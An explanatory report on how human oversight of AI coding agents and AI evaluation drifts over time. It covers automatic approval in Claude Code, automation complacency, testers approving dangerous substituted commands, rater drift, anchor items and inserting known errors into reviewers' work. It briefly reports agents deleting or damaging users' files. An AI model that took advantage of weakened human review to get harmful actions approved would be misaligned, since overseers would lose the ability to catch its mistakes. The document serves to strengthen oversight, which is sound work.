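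We can't tell from the study which of the two readings is right, because it didn't record how many wrong or harmful actions users missed. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 90 turns in 1,000, each time to stop a real mistake. She caught 90% of the mistakes if 100 turns contained one, but only 30% if she had moved on to harder work and 300 turns did. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the extra interruptions.

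Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. But an agent can do damage while completing a task, so a higher success rate doesn't show that staff missed fewer problems.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

Anthropic published the study 152 days after the earliest sign-ups in the sample. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day.

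Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a steady accumulation of trust, but the same curve could appear if people who use it less often gradually drop out. Suppose one new user in ten uses automatic approval in 40% of sessions from the first day, while the other nine use it in 18% and quit before their hundredth session. The average would be about 20% for newcomers and 40% at 750 sessions, although nobody had changed their behaviour. Comparing long-term users' later sessions with their first ones would show how much they had changed.

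Default settings also affect the results. Someone who wanted automatic approval from the beginning but took 30 sessions to find the setting would look like someone who had slowly learned to trust the agent, a possibility Anthropic mentions. In August 2026 the company changed the default on its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look risky. A repeat of the study would therefore probably find a different curve, even if people learned about the agent in the same way.

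People may also turn on automatic approval because they are tired of answering requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files, 80 of which (28%) involved automatic approval. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. The 28% share falls within the 20% to 40% of sessions in which Claude Code users had automatic approval on. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show that automatic approval makes harm more likely.

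### Complacency in a flight simulator

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, investigated complacency decades before coding agents existed. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, which occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own judgment. It leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a deleted file because the agent didn't mention it, and errors of commission, such as running a harmful command because the agent suggested it.

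In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults for complacency using a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions. The computer corrected the malfunctions it detected, and participants had ten seconds to notice any it missed and press a key. The researchers had warned them that the computer wasn't completely reliable.

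Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for some participants and nine (56.25%) in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After 100 minutes, spread over four sessions, the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

In the first block, people with steady automation caught about as many of the computer's misses as people with changing automation. In every later block, they caught significantly fewer. After the fourth block, the group with changing automation was catching more than 80%, while the steady group's rate stayed low. When the automation stopped altogether, the steady group improved but still didn't catch up.

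Each malfunction disappeared after ten seconds, so participants who had stopped watching the meters had little chance to learn from the ones they missed and could go on thinking the computer was doing well. Competing tasks also mattered. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the meters was their only job. Programmers who do other work while an agent runs, as some did in METR's second trial, are in the riskier situation.

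People whose computer always missed seven of 16 malfunctions were no more alert than people whose computer always missed two. The researchers concluded that complacency comes from steady performance rather than high reliability. But each group had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Coding agents are also less steady than the simulator's computer. They may do well on one task and badly on the next, which may keep their users more alert.

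According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it, so 750 sessions may not make someone a better overseer. But the research doesn't show that experienced users are worse at it than newcomers. Complacency appeared in the simulator after about 20 minutes, so newcomers to Claude Code could have it too.

### What people catch at permission requests

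Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test with a current coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals.

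Only 143 people (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like complacency or habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes habituation in research on security warnings, where people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

The decline is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how many were in the late group or whether the vendor randomly chose when each tester saw the command. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. And Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with its automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

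Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. If real users do nearly as badly, turning off manual approval removes only a weak safeguard, which makes the rise in automatic approval less worrying. Researchers don't yet know whether users catch more by watching the agent and interrupting it. They could find out by showing the same dangerous commands to people who use automatic approval and counting how many stop the agent in time.

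Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which Anthropic sees as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because an attentive reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were harmless and useful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people can disagree with a plan for many reasons besides danger.

Some approval requests give even an attentive user too little information to judge them. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the request had been uninformative.

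People who supervise one part of an agent's work carefully may neglect another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions this way more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Reviewing the finished code is a form of oversight, but it can't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

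### Knowledge of the subject and practice with the tool

Experienced users might supervise an agent better because they have practised with it or because they know more about the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise in that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce.

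Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded. Anthropic counted a success as verified if there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests or committed code.

| Result | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. Being a programmer mattered less than knowing the subject. People in software jobs had a verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else.

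The study didn't measure practice with Claude Code. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's Economic Index report on ordinary Claude conversations. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing users on the same tasks, and about 4 with further controls.

Knowledge of the subject looks like a better predictor of success than length of use, since even intermediate users' verified success rate was at least 13 points higher than novices'. But the two studies covered different products and defined success differently. The Economic Index report also grouped together everyone with less than six months' use, which would hide any improvement in the first weeks.

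The expertise ratings may also partly reflect practice with the tool. Users may learn through experience with Claude to ask it to verify its work, which would make them look more expert in the subject. Anthropic could separate subject expertise from experience with Claude by adding each user's number of previous sessions, which it counted in its autonomy study, to the analysis. Claude also judged expertise and success from the same transcript. If it had to correct a user repeatedly, it might rate the user as a novice and the session as a failure for the same reason.

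*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compared how a project's core developers and its occasional contributors handled 6,819 accepted code contributions by agents. Core developers engaged more deeply in reviews, while occasional contributors tended to accept code even when checks were incomplete. Core developers know the project better, but they also have to maintain the code afterwards, which gives them another reason to be careful.

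### When an update changes the errors

Practice with a model teaches users where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with a game in which online workers sorted boxes as defective or not defective. An AI called Marvin suggested an answer for each box. Accepting the suggestion earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead choose a perfectly accurate calculation, which earned nothing.

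Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern. It might fail on every blue square, for example. Accepting every answer earned nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A player who had learned the pattern could accept only the right answers and earn 3.2 cents per box.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers gave some players a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. If its errors all fall on boxes that the old version got right, a player who keeps following the old pattern accepts right answers on 65% of boxes and wrong ones on 15%. The player's earnings then fall to just 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per box, even though Marvin has become more accurate.

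In the experiment, players whose updated AI made new errors did worse than players who kept the old version, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. When the update removed some errors without adding any, players did better. Those who met new errors eventually recovered, but they found out after every box whether they had been right, whereas someone supervising a coding agent may not discover a new kind of bug for weeks.

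Bansal and colleagues define an updated model's compatibility score as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 for models predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, even though the new models performed better overall. The old models were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, so ordinary updates may be less disruptive. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, and the initial gains came with little loss of performance.

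Echterhoff, Faghri and Vemulapalli (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found that updates to language models also made them fail on some questions they had previously answered correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports similar losses when newer models judge whether documents are relevant to a search, including models that had improved overall.

Users can adjust if they know a model has changed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chats of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They had settled into regular ways of phrasing requests, but with GPT-4 they began to vary their phrasing again, about as much as new users do. This shows that they experimented, but not that they learned where GPT-4 failed.

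Some changes are hard to notice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to five chatbots every day for a month. In late September, Mistral's answers about presidential actions moved 40% closer to the others' average in a single step. Users would have seen little more than a renamed option. Even when people know about an update, they may not know what it changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this "update opacity" and argues that it slows relearning. This opacity may also lead people to defer to the new version simply because it is newer.

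Claude Code's users don't seem to have become more cautious after each new model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic saw no sudden changes in their length when it released models. But these turns are so rare that they show little about how most people responded.

No one seems to have published an experiment like Bansal's with a current coding agent. The closest real-world case may be the trouble GPT-6 Astra had with instructions saved for earlier models.

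## Measuring whether the judge or the model has changed

A reviewer who accepts more of a model's work than she did three months ago may be seeing better work, or she may have become less strict. Exam boards face the same question when an examiner gives higher marks in the second week than in the first.

Most exam boards in England check on-screen marking by "seeding", according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) by Ofqual, the exams regulator. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a mark for each. The board mixes these seeds at random into an examiner's work without saying which they are. An examiner whose marks are very different from the agreed ones may have to stop and retrain. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner marks, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016).

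### How much examiners drift

In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) had ten people mark 134 essays by Japanese university students. Each marker scored a quarter of the essays on each of four days, in their own random order, on a five-point scale. Uto then estimated how severe each marker was each day. One unit of severity equals one standard deviation in the students' writing ability, and a negative number means the marker was lenient.

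| Marker | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| 9 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 |

Marker 6 became more lenient by almost half a standard deviation in three days, and marker 4 shifted one way and then the other. None of the other markers moved by more than 0.2, and marker 9 hardly changed. Shifts this small may be noise, since the daily estimates were typically off by 0.14 to 0.24 in Uto's simulations with ten markers and 100 or 200 essays.

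Uto also checked the method on people who drifted on purpose. One extra marker had instructions to become stricter every day, and that marker's estimated severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32.

Larger studies have also found drift, but it doesn't always affect scores much. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes a study by Congdon and McQueen in which the severity of 16 raters changed significantly over seven days of marking work by 8,285 pupils. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge followed a large American testing programme for three years and estimated that drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. That estimate comes from *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary by the researchers' employer, Measurement Incorporated.

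Both results can be true, because individual changes partly cancel out in a large group. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) found that raters drifted towards the group's mean, so the harsh ones would have become more lenient and the lenient ones harsher. If a company relies on one or two reviewers to judge a model, their changes don't cancel out this way.

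### Letting severity change with time

The usual tool for this kind of analysis is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989:

ln(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the rater gives a score of *k*, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the score just below it, so the left side is the log-odds of the higher score. Step difficulty accounts for some scores being harder to reach than others, such as when markers readily give a 4 but rarely a 5. In an AI evaluation, "ability" would refer to the model and "item difficulty" to the task.

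In this form, each rater has one severity for the whole period. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* calls that assumption too stringent, since real raters fluctuate. To capture drift, researchers estimate a separate severity for each rater at each time. Uto's version also assumes that a rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's, and estimates how much each rater's severity tends to change. This helps when there are few ratings per day, because a few odd ratings are less likely to look like a change of standards. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also considers that a rating may depend on the work the rater has just seen.

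Uto multiplies the right side of the model's equation by 1.7, a conventional scaling factor, so marker 6's change in severity of 0.46 between the first and third days raised the log-odds of the higher score by 0.78, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. If an essay was equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 from this marker on the first day, the 4 would be more than twice as likely as the 3 by the third day.

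But the equation alone can't separate a change in the judge from a change in the model. Suppose an evaluator's scores for a model all rise by one unit of log-odds between January and June. The model's ability may have risen by one, or the evaluator's severity may have fallen by one. Only the difference between ability and severity appears in the equation, so both explanations fit the scores equally well. Uto could tell them apart because the essays stayed the same and different people marked the same essay on different days, and an AI evaluation also has to keep something the same.

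### Designs that separate the causes

| Design | What it holds constant | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items judged blind at intervals | The outputs | Change in the judge |
| Old and new models' outputs mixed without labels | The judge and the date | Difference between the models |
| Random order | Average position in the session | Removes fatigue and order effects from the comparison |
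| New judges added at staggered dates | The date, or the amount of exposure | Effect of exposure, separately from changes over the calendar |

Anchor items are the AI evaluator's equivalent of seeds. When the accounting firm gives Marek its anchors in March and September, he shouldn't know which entries are anchors, or he may take more care over them.

To compare two versions of the model, the firm can run both on the same 100 invoices, remove anything that identifies the version, and give Marek all 200 entries in random order. He then applies the same standard to both versions, however strict he is that day. If the old version is no longer available, the firm can use its stored entries. Random order matters because a run of early mistakes can affect how people judge what follows, and tired reviewers may miss more mistakes.

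Staggered start dates show whether exposure is what changes the judge. Suppose the firm recruits a group of reviewers and randomly decides who starts in January, April or July. They might accept these shares of the model's entries:

| Start | Accepted in January | Accepted in April | Accepted in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 72% | 78% | 82% |
| April | | 72% | 78% |
| July | | | 72% |

Newcomers accept 72% of entries whenever they start, and every group accepts more as it gains experience, so the rise comes from exposure. If the July newcomers had also accepted 82%, that would probably mean the entries had improved or the invoices had become easier. Comparing both model versions on the same invoices could show which.

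The start dates have to be random, because people who apply in July may differ from those who applied in January. The new arrivals may also affect everyone else's standards. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), a study of a national exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014, reports that large influxes of new raters destabilised the whole group. Reviewers in the experiment should probably not discuss their verdicts with each other.

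### How many anchors it takes

A few anchors won't reveal a small change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the method on language-model judges. People had scored the anchors beforehand, and the current judge rescored them at regular intervals. Partway through, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale.

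With 50 anchors and one repeat for every 20 ordinary items, Li detected the change in only 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one repeat for every five items, Li detected it in every run on one dataset and in 83% of runs on another. The first setup produced about 45 anchor scores after the change, and the second about 180. Exam boards also typically use one seed in 20, which may be enough to catch an examiner whose marking is far off but not one who has become slightly more generous.

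Checking too often causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Li describes a common practice in which a team tests for a change at the 5% significance level every time a new anchor score arrives. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and on the first set of data this practice produced false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1, which grows when the anchor scores move away from their original level. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets gain nothing on average, so the chance that the stake ever grows tenfold is at most one in ten, no matter how often anyone checks. Li ran several such bets at once and raised the threshold to compensate. The method gave false alarms in 3% of runs. People who review a model's work could also avoid most of the problem by scheduling a few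 checks in advance.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

Once anchors have shown how a reviewer has changed, they can also be used to correct the reviewer's verdicts. Suppose a new reviewer accepts 95% of a model's good outputs and 20% of its bad ones. Some months later she accepts 98% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. The model hasn't changed, and 70% of its outputs are good throughout. Her acceptance rate is

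0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5% at first, and

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 82.1% later.

A manager who saw only these rates would think the model had improved by almost ten percentage points. Reviewing more outputs wouldn't correct this mistake. If she had reviewed 1,000 each time, the standard error of the rise would be less than two points, so the rise would look highly significant even though the model hadn't improved.

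Let *q* be the acceptance rate, *h* the share of good outputs she accepts, *f* the share of bad outputs she accepts, and *p* the share of outputs that are really good. Then q = hp + f(1 − p), which rearranges to

p = (q − f) / (h − f).

The first set of numbers gives (0.725 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.70. The second gives (0.821 − 0.45) / (0.98 − 0.45) = 0.70. The correction recovers the true value both times.

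Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models, and estimates *h* and *f* from a set of outputs with known answers. The same arithmetic works for a human reviewer, but *h* and *f* have to be up to date. If the manager corrected the later acceptance rate with the reviewer's original rates, the result would be (0.821 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 82.8%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 82.1%.

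It is uncertain how long such rates stay valid for people. Park describes a 2009 study by Harik and colleagues of a clinical skills exam, in which corrections for rater severity worked within one or two months but were ineffective or even counterproductive after five or six. The study covered only one exam, but it suggests that a reviewer's rates from last year are of little use.

### When the correction becomes unstable

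The correction divides by *h* − *f*, which measures how well the reviewer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. When that difference is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other numbers. If *h* and *f* are equal, the reviewer accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate, so her verdicts contain no information about *p* and the formula divides by zero.

The table shows the approximate standard error of the corrected estimate when 70% of outputs are good and the reviewer judges 1,000 ordinary outputs, 100 good anchors and 100 bad anchors.

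| Good outputs accepted (h) | Bad outputs accepted (f) | Acceptance rate (q) | Standard error of p, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 3.2 |
| 98% | 45% | 82.1% | 4.1 |
| 98% | 80% | 92.6% | 9.8 |
| 98% | 93% | 96.5% | 27 |

In the last row, the 95% confidence interval would be more than 100 points wide, so the estimate is useless. Even the difference between the first two rows has a standard error of about five points, so a real five-point improvement in the model could easily go unnoticed.

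Researchers have run into this problem with AI judges. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the correction for one set of data relied on only three labelled negative cases, so the estimate of *f* could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge that flagged no defects in a batch, and concludes that this puts no limit on how many defects there were. Approvals from a human reviewer who has stopped rejecting anything are equally uninformative.

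Mixing old and new outputs gives some protection, because the same *h* and *f* apply to both. The difference in acceptance is then (*h* − *f*) times the real difference in quality, so even without anchors it shows which outputs are better, but it understates by how much. For the later reviewer, a model that went from 70% to 80% good outputs would appear to improve by only 5.3 points.

### When the anchors mislead

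Evaluators often take anchors from work that someone has already judged, and their choice of anchors can make a judge appear to drift when she hasn't changed. Suppose the firm picks 100 entries that the new reviewer accepted and 100 that she rejected, and has her judge them again. Each group includes some entries she misjudged the first time. If her error rates are the same as before and her new mistakes are independent of the old ones, she will now accept about 89 of the first group and 30 of the second. Her acceptance rate on the anchors will rise from 50% to 59%.

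This happens because the sample contains too many rejected entries. In a sample with the original proportions, 72.5% accepted and 27.5% rejected, the errors in each direction cancel out. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, show that the way old exam papers are selected for re-marking can make the usual statistics misleading. Reweighting the results to account for the selection corrects the statistics' expected values, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found that only an analysis that accounted for the selection was effective.

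Reviewers may also recognise anchors they have seen before. Suppose the later reviewer recognises 40% of the anchors and remembers the right answers. She then appears to accept 98.8% of good outputs and only 27% of bad ones, and the correction gives 77% instead of 70%. The firm can avoid this by collecting a large set of anchors and randomly dividing it between March and September, so that she never sees the same one twice. This takes more anchors because the two halves won't be identical. Asking reviewers afterwards to guess which entries were anchors, or which came from the old model, would show whether the blinding worked.

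An anchor can also go out of date. If the tax rules change in July, an entry that was correct in March becomes wrong, and a reviewer who rejects it will look too strict. Li recommends relabelling anchors periodically against the current standard. If the firm uses the old and new sets together for a while, it can tell a change in the reviewer from a change in the anchors.

The most worrying possibility is that the anchors are easier to judge than new work. A better model may make fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose the reviewer accepts 45% of the bad anchors but 60% of the bad outputs in her current work. Her acceptance rate is then 86.6%, and the correction gives 78.5% instead of the true 70%, an error that her performance on the anchors would not reveal.

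*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) explicitly relies on this kind of assumption. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. They measured its error rates on 164 pairs, then assumed the same rates for all 65,704. Their confidence intervals account for the small sample, but not for the possibility that the other pairs were harder. The best protection is to keep drawing anchors at random from recent work and have experts check them thoroughly, although this takes more work than reusing an old set.

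Anchors can also miss a change that affects only some kinds of task. For example, a reviewer might become careless about handwritten invoices but not printed ones. Li pooled anchors from all topics and acknowledges that this makes a change on one topic harder to detect. Separate estimates for each kind of task would help, but each would need enough anchors of its own.

### Ratings with no right answer

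Nobody can calculate *h* and *f* for outputs with no known answer, but repeated items can still show whether people judge consistently. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in their own fields. Each rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, then did the same again after a median of 23 days. The human-written idea was an anchor, and participants didn't know it would return.

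The anchor's average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is much stronger. The correlation between the two sets of ratings, measured in a way that also counts shifts in level, was only 0.59. The researchers calculated that one person's rating of one idea would have to move by about 4.4 points before they could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. If the errors were independent, averaging each person's ratings of 20 anchors would lower that threshold to about one point.

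Between the two rounds, the researchers adjusted their AI system to select ideas that matched the first ratings. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. After the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the anchor, the difference was −0.16, and they concluded that the apparent improvement had disappeared. But the interval around that figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it doesn't rule out a real improvement of 0.29.

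The single human-written anchor may also have been a poor guide to how people's ratings of the AI ideas drifted. It was based on a published paper and scored much higher than the AI ideas, so it may have looked better only because people had just read more AI ideas. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which made them accidental anchors. Ratings of the AI ideas that weren't repeated were 0.57 points higher in the second round. Since ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 overall, this implies that ratings of the repeated ones hardly changed, assuming that the overlap was similar for everyone. If so, adjusting by the human-written anchor overcorrected, and some of the improvement was real. The researchers recommend using more than one repeated item.

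Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity. Other studies suggest that criteria change while people read a model's output. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) uses Shankar and colleagues' term "criteria drift" for the way people discover and revise their criteria as they go. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers over three rounds merged separate criteria into a few general impressions, and tended to treat length and a large number of references as signs of quality. The task also became simpler over the rounds, so we can't attribute all of the drift to experience.

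A change in criteria may be an improvement. A reviewer who starts checking whether references exist will rightly give lower scores to the same answers. If the correct answer isn't known, a repeated item can show that her judgment has changed but not whether it has improved.

Consistency can also vary between parts of the same judgment. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but chose different labels. One reader's work on ancient literature is weak evidence about people who rate AI, but it is a reason to repeat the whole task rather than only the part that is easiest to score.

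Having several people judge the same outputs can partly make up for the lack of a right answer. Park uses statistical models that infer an essay's likely quality from the pattern of raters' scores and estimate how well each rater tells good essays from bad. In Park's simulations, changes in this ability affected the accuracy of the final classification more than changes in how harshly raters scored did. These models work best when raters make different mistakes, because if the whole panel has learned to accept the same kind of plausible error, their agreement will look like accuracy.

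Evaluators sometimes have to wait to check their ratings. It may be unclear in March whether a research idea is good, but if someone tries it over the following year, evaluators can compare the result with the ratings they gave in March and April.

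## Keeping testers and supervisors accurate over time

Anchor items can show that a reviewer has started to miss more errors, but they don't help her catch them. Airports have worked on that problem for decades, because a baggage screener may look at X-ray images for years without seeing a real bomb.

### Why people miss rare errors

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

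Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added known cases to the ordinary work of radiologists who screen for breast cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Because the cancers were the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. That comparison is weaker, since the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

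If the effect carries over to AI, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. At Wolfe's rates, a reviewer checking 1,000 invoice entries would miss 35 errors if 500 entries were wrong, and three if only ten were wrong. Fewer errors would get through with the better model, but a manager who tested the reviewer on a set half full of errors would think she catches 93% of them, when in her ordinary work she catches 70%. This is a good reason to scatter anchor items through normal work instead of giving them in a separate session.

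### How airports insert threats

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was one of the stored pictures. If it was, she inspects the image again with the picture removed.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that threat image projection shows screeners threats more often, gives them regular feedback and measures how many they catch. At many airports in Europe, a screener whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

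Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on 102 students who searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. For half the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and revealed the answer after each extra display. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms.

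The benefit didn't spread to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the inserted displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain why only that letter became easier to find.

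The inserted displays also helped students who received no feedback revealing the answers. In a fourth experiment, students' detection rate for the more frequently inserted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, averaged over groups with and without feedback. For the other letter, only the group with feedback improved, and the evidence for that was weak. The researchers still recommend feedback because people who miss an inserted target would otherwise not know it was there.

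Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got less encouraging results. They compared two ways of searching images for simulated tumours or letters. In one, two people searched every image separately and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With the extra images, people caught more of the real targets but also reported more that weren't there, and the researchers found no convincing improvement in how well people told targets from non-targets. Each arrangement had only 13 or 14 searchers, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

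Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and that they also increased false alarms. But Chen and Howe cite two later studies, of baggage screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer, in which bursts made people better at distinguishing targets. The effect wears off within a few dozen images, so the bursts have to be repeated.

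Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues cite field research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that didn't, though the airports may have differed in other ways. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that insertions help people catch rare targets of the same kind, but it is much less clear whether people become more discerning or just more suspicious.

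### Inserting errors into a model's work

The accounting firm could mix wrong entries that its model made in the past into Marek's work, without labels, and tell him after each one whether he caught it. Like screeners, Marek should know that the firm does this, but not which entries it has inserted. The software must keep those entries out of the books even if he approves them, and software for a coding agent would have to stop an inserted command from running. Anthropic's test of permission requests used a substitution like this once per person. Repeating it with feedback would show whether people improve.

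The firm can calculate how many errors it needs. If *p* is the catch rate it expects, *d* is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence, then

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62.

So 62 inserted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 80% to within ten percentage points. If Marek reviews 100 entries a day and three of them contain inserted errors, reaching 62 takes 21 working days. Estimating the rate to within five points would take 246 inserted errors, or about four months.

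Tracking how the reviewer's catch rate changes with exposure takes more errors. With 62 in spring and 62 in autumn, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points, so the firm could easily miss a fall from 80% to 70%. It would need about 290 errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Pooling the results of ten reviewers would reach that number in ten days, but would show only the team's average.

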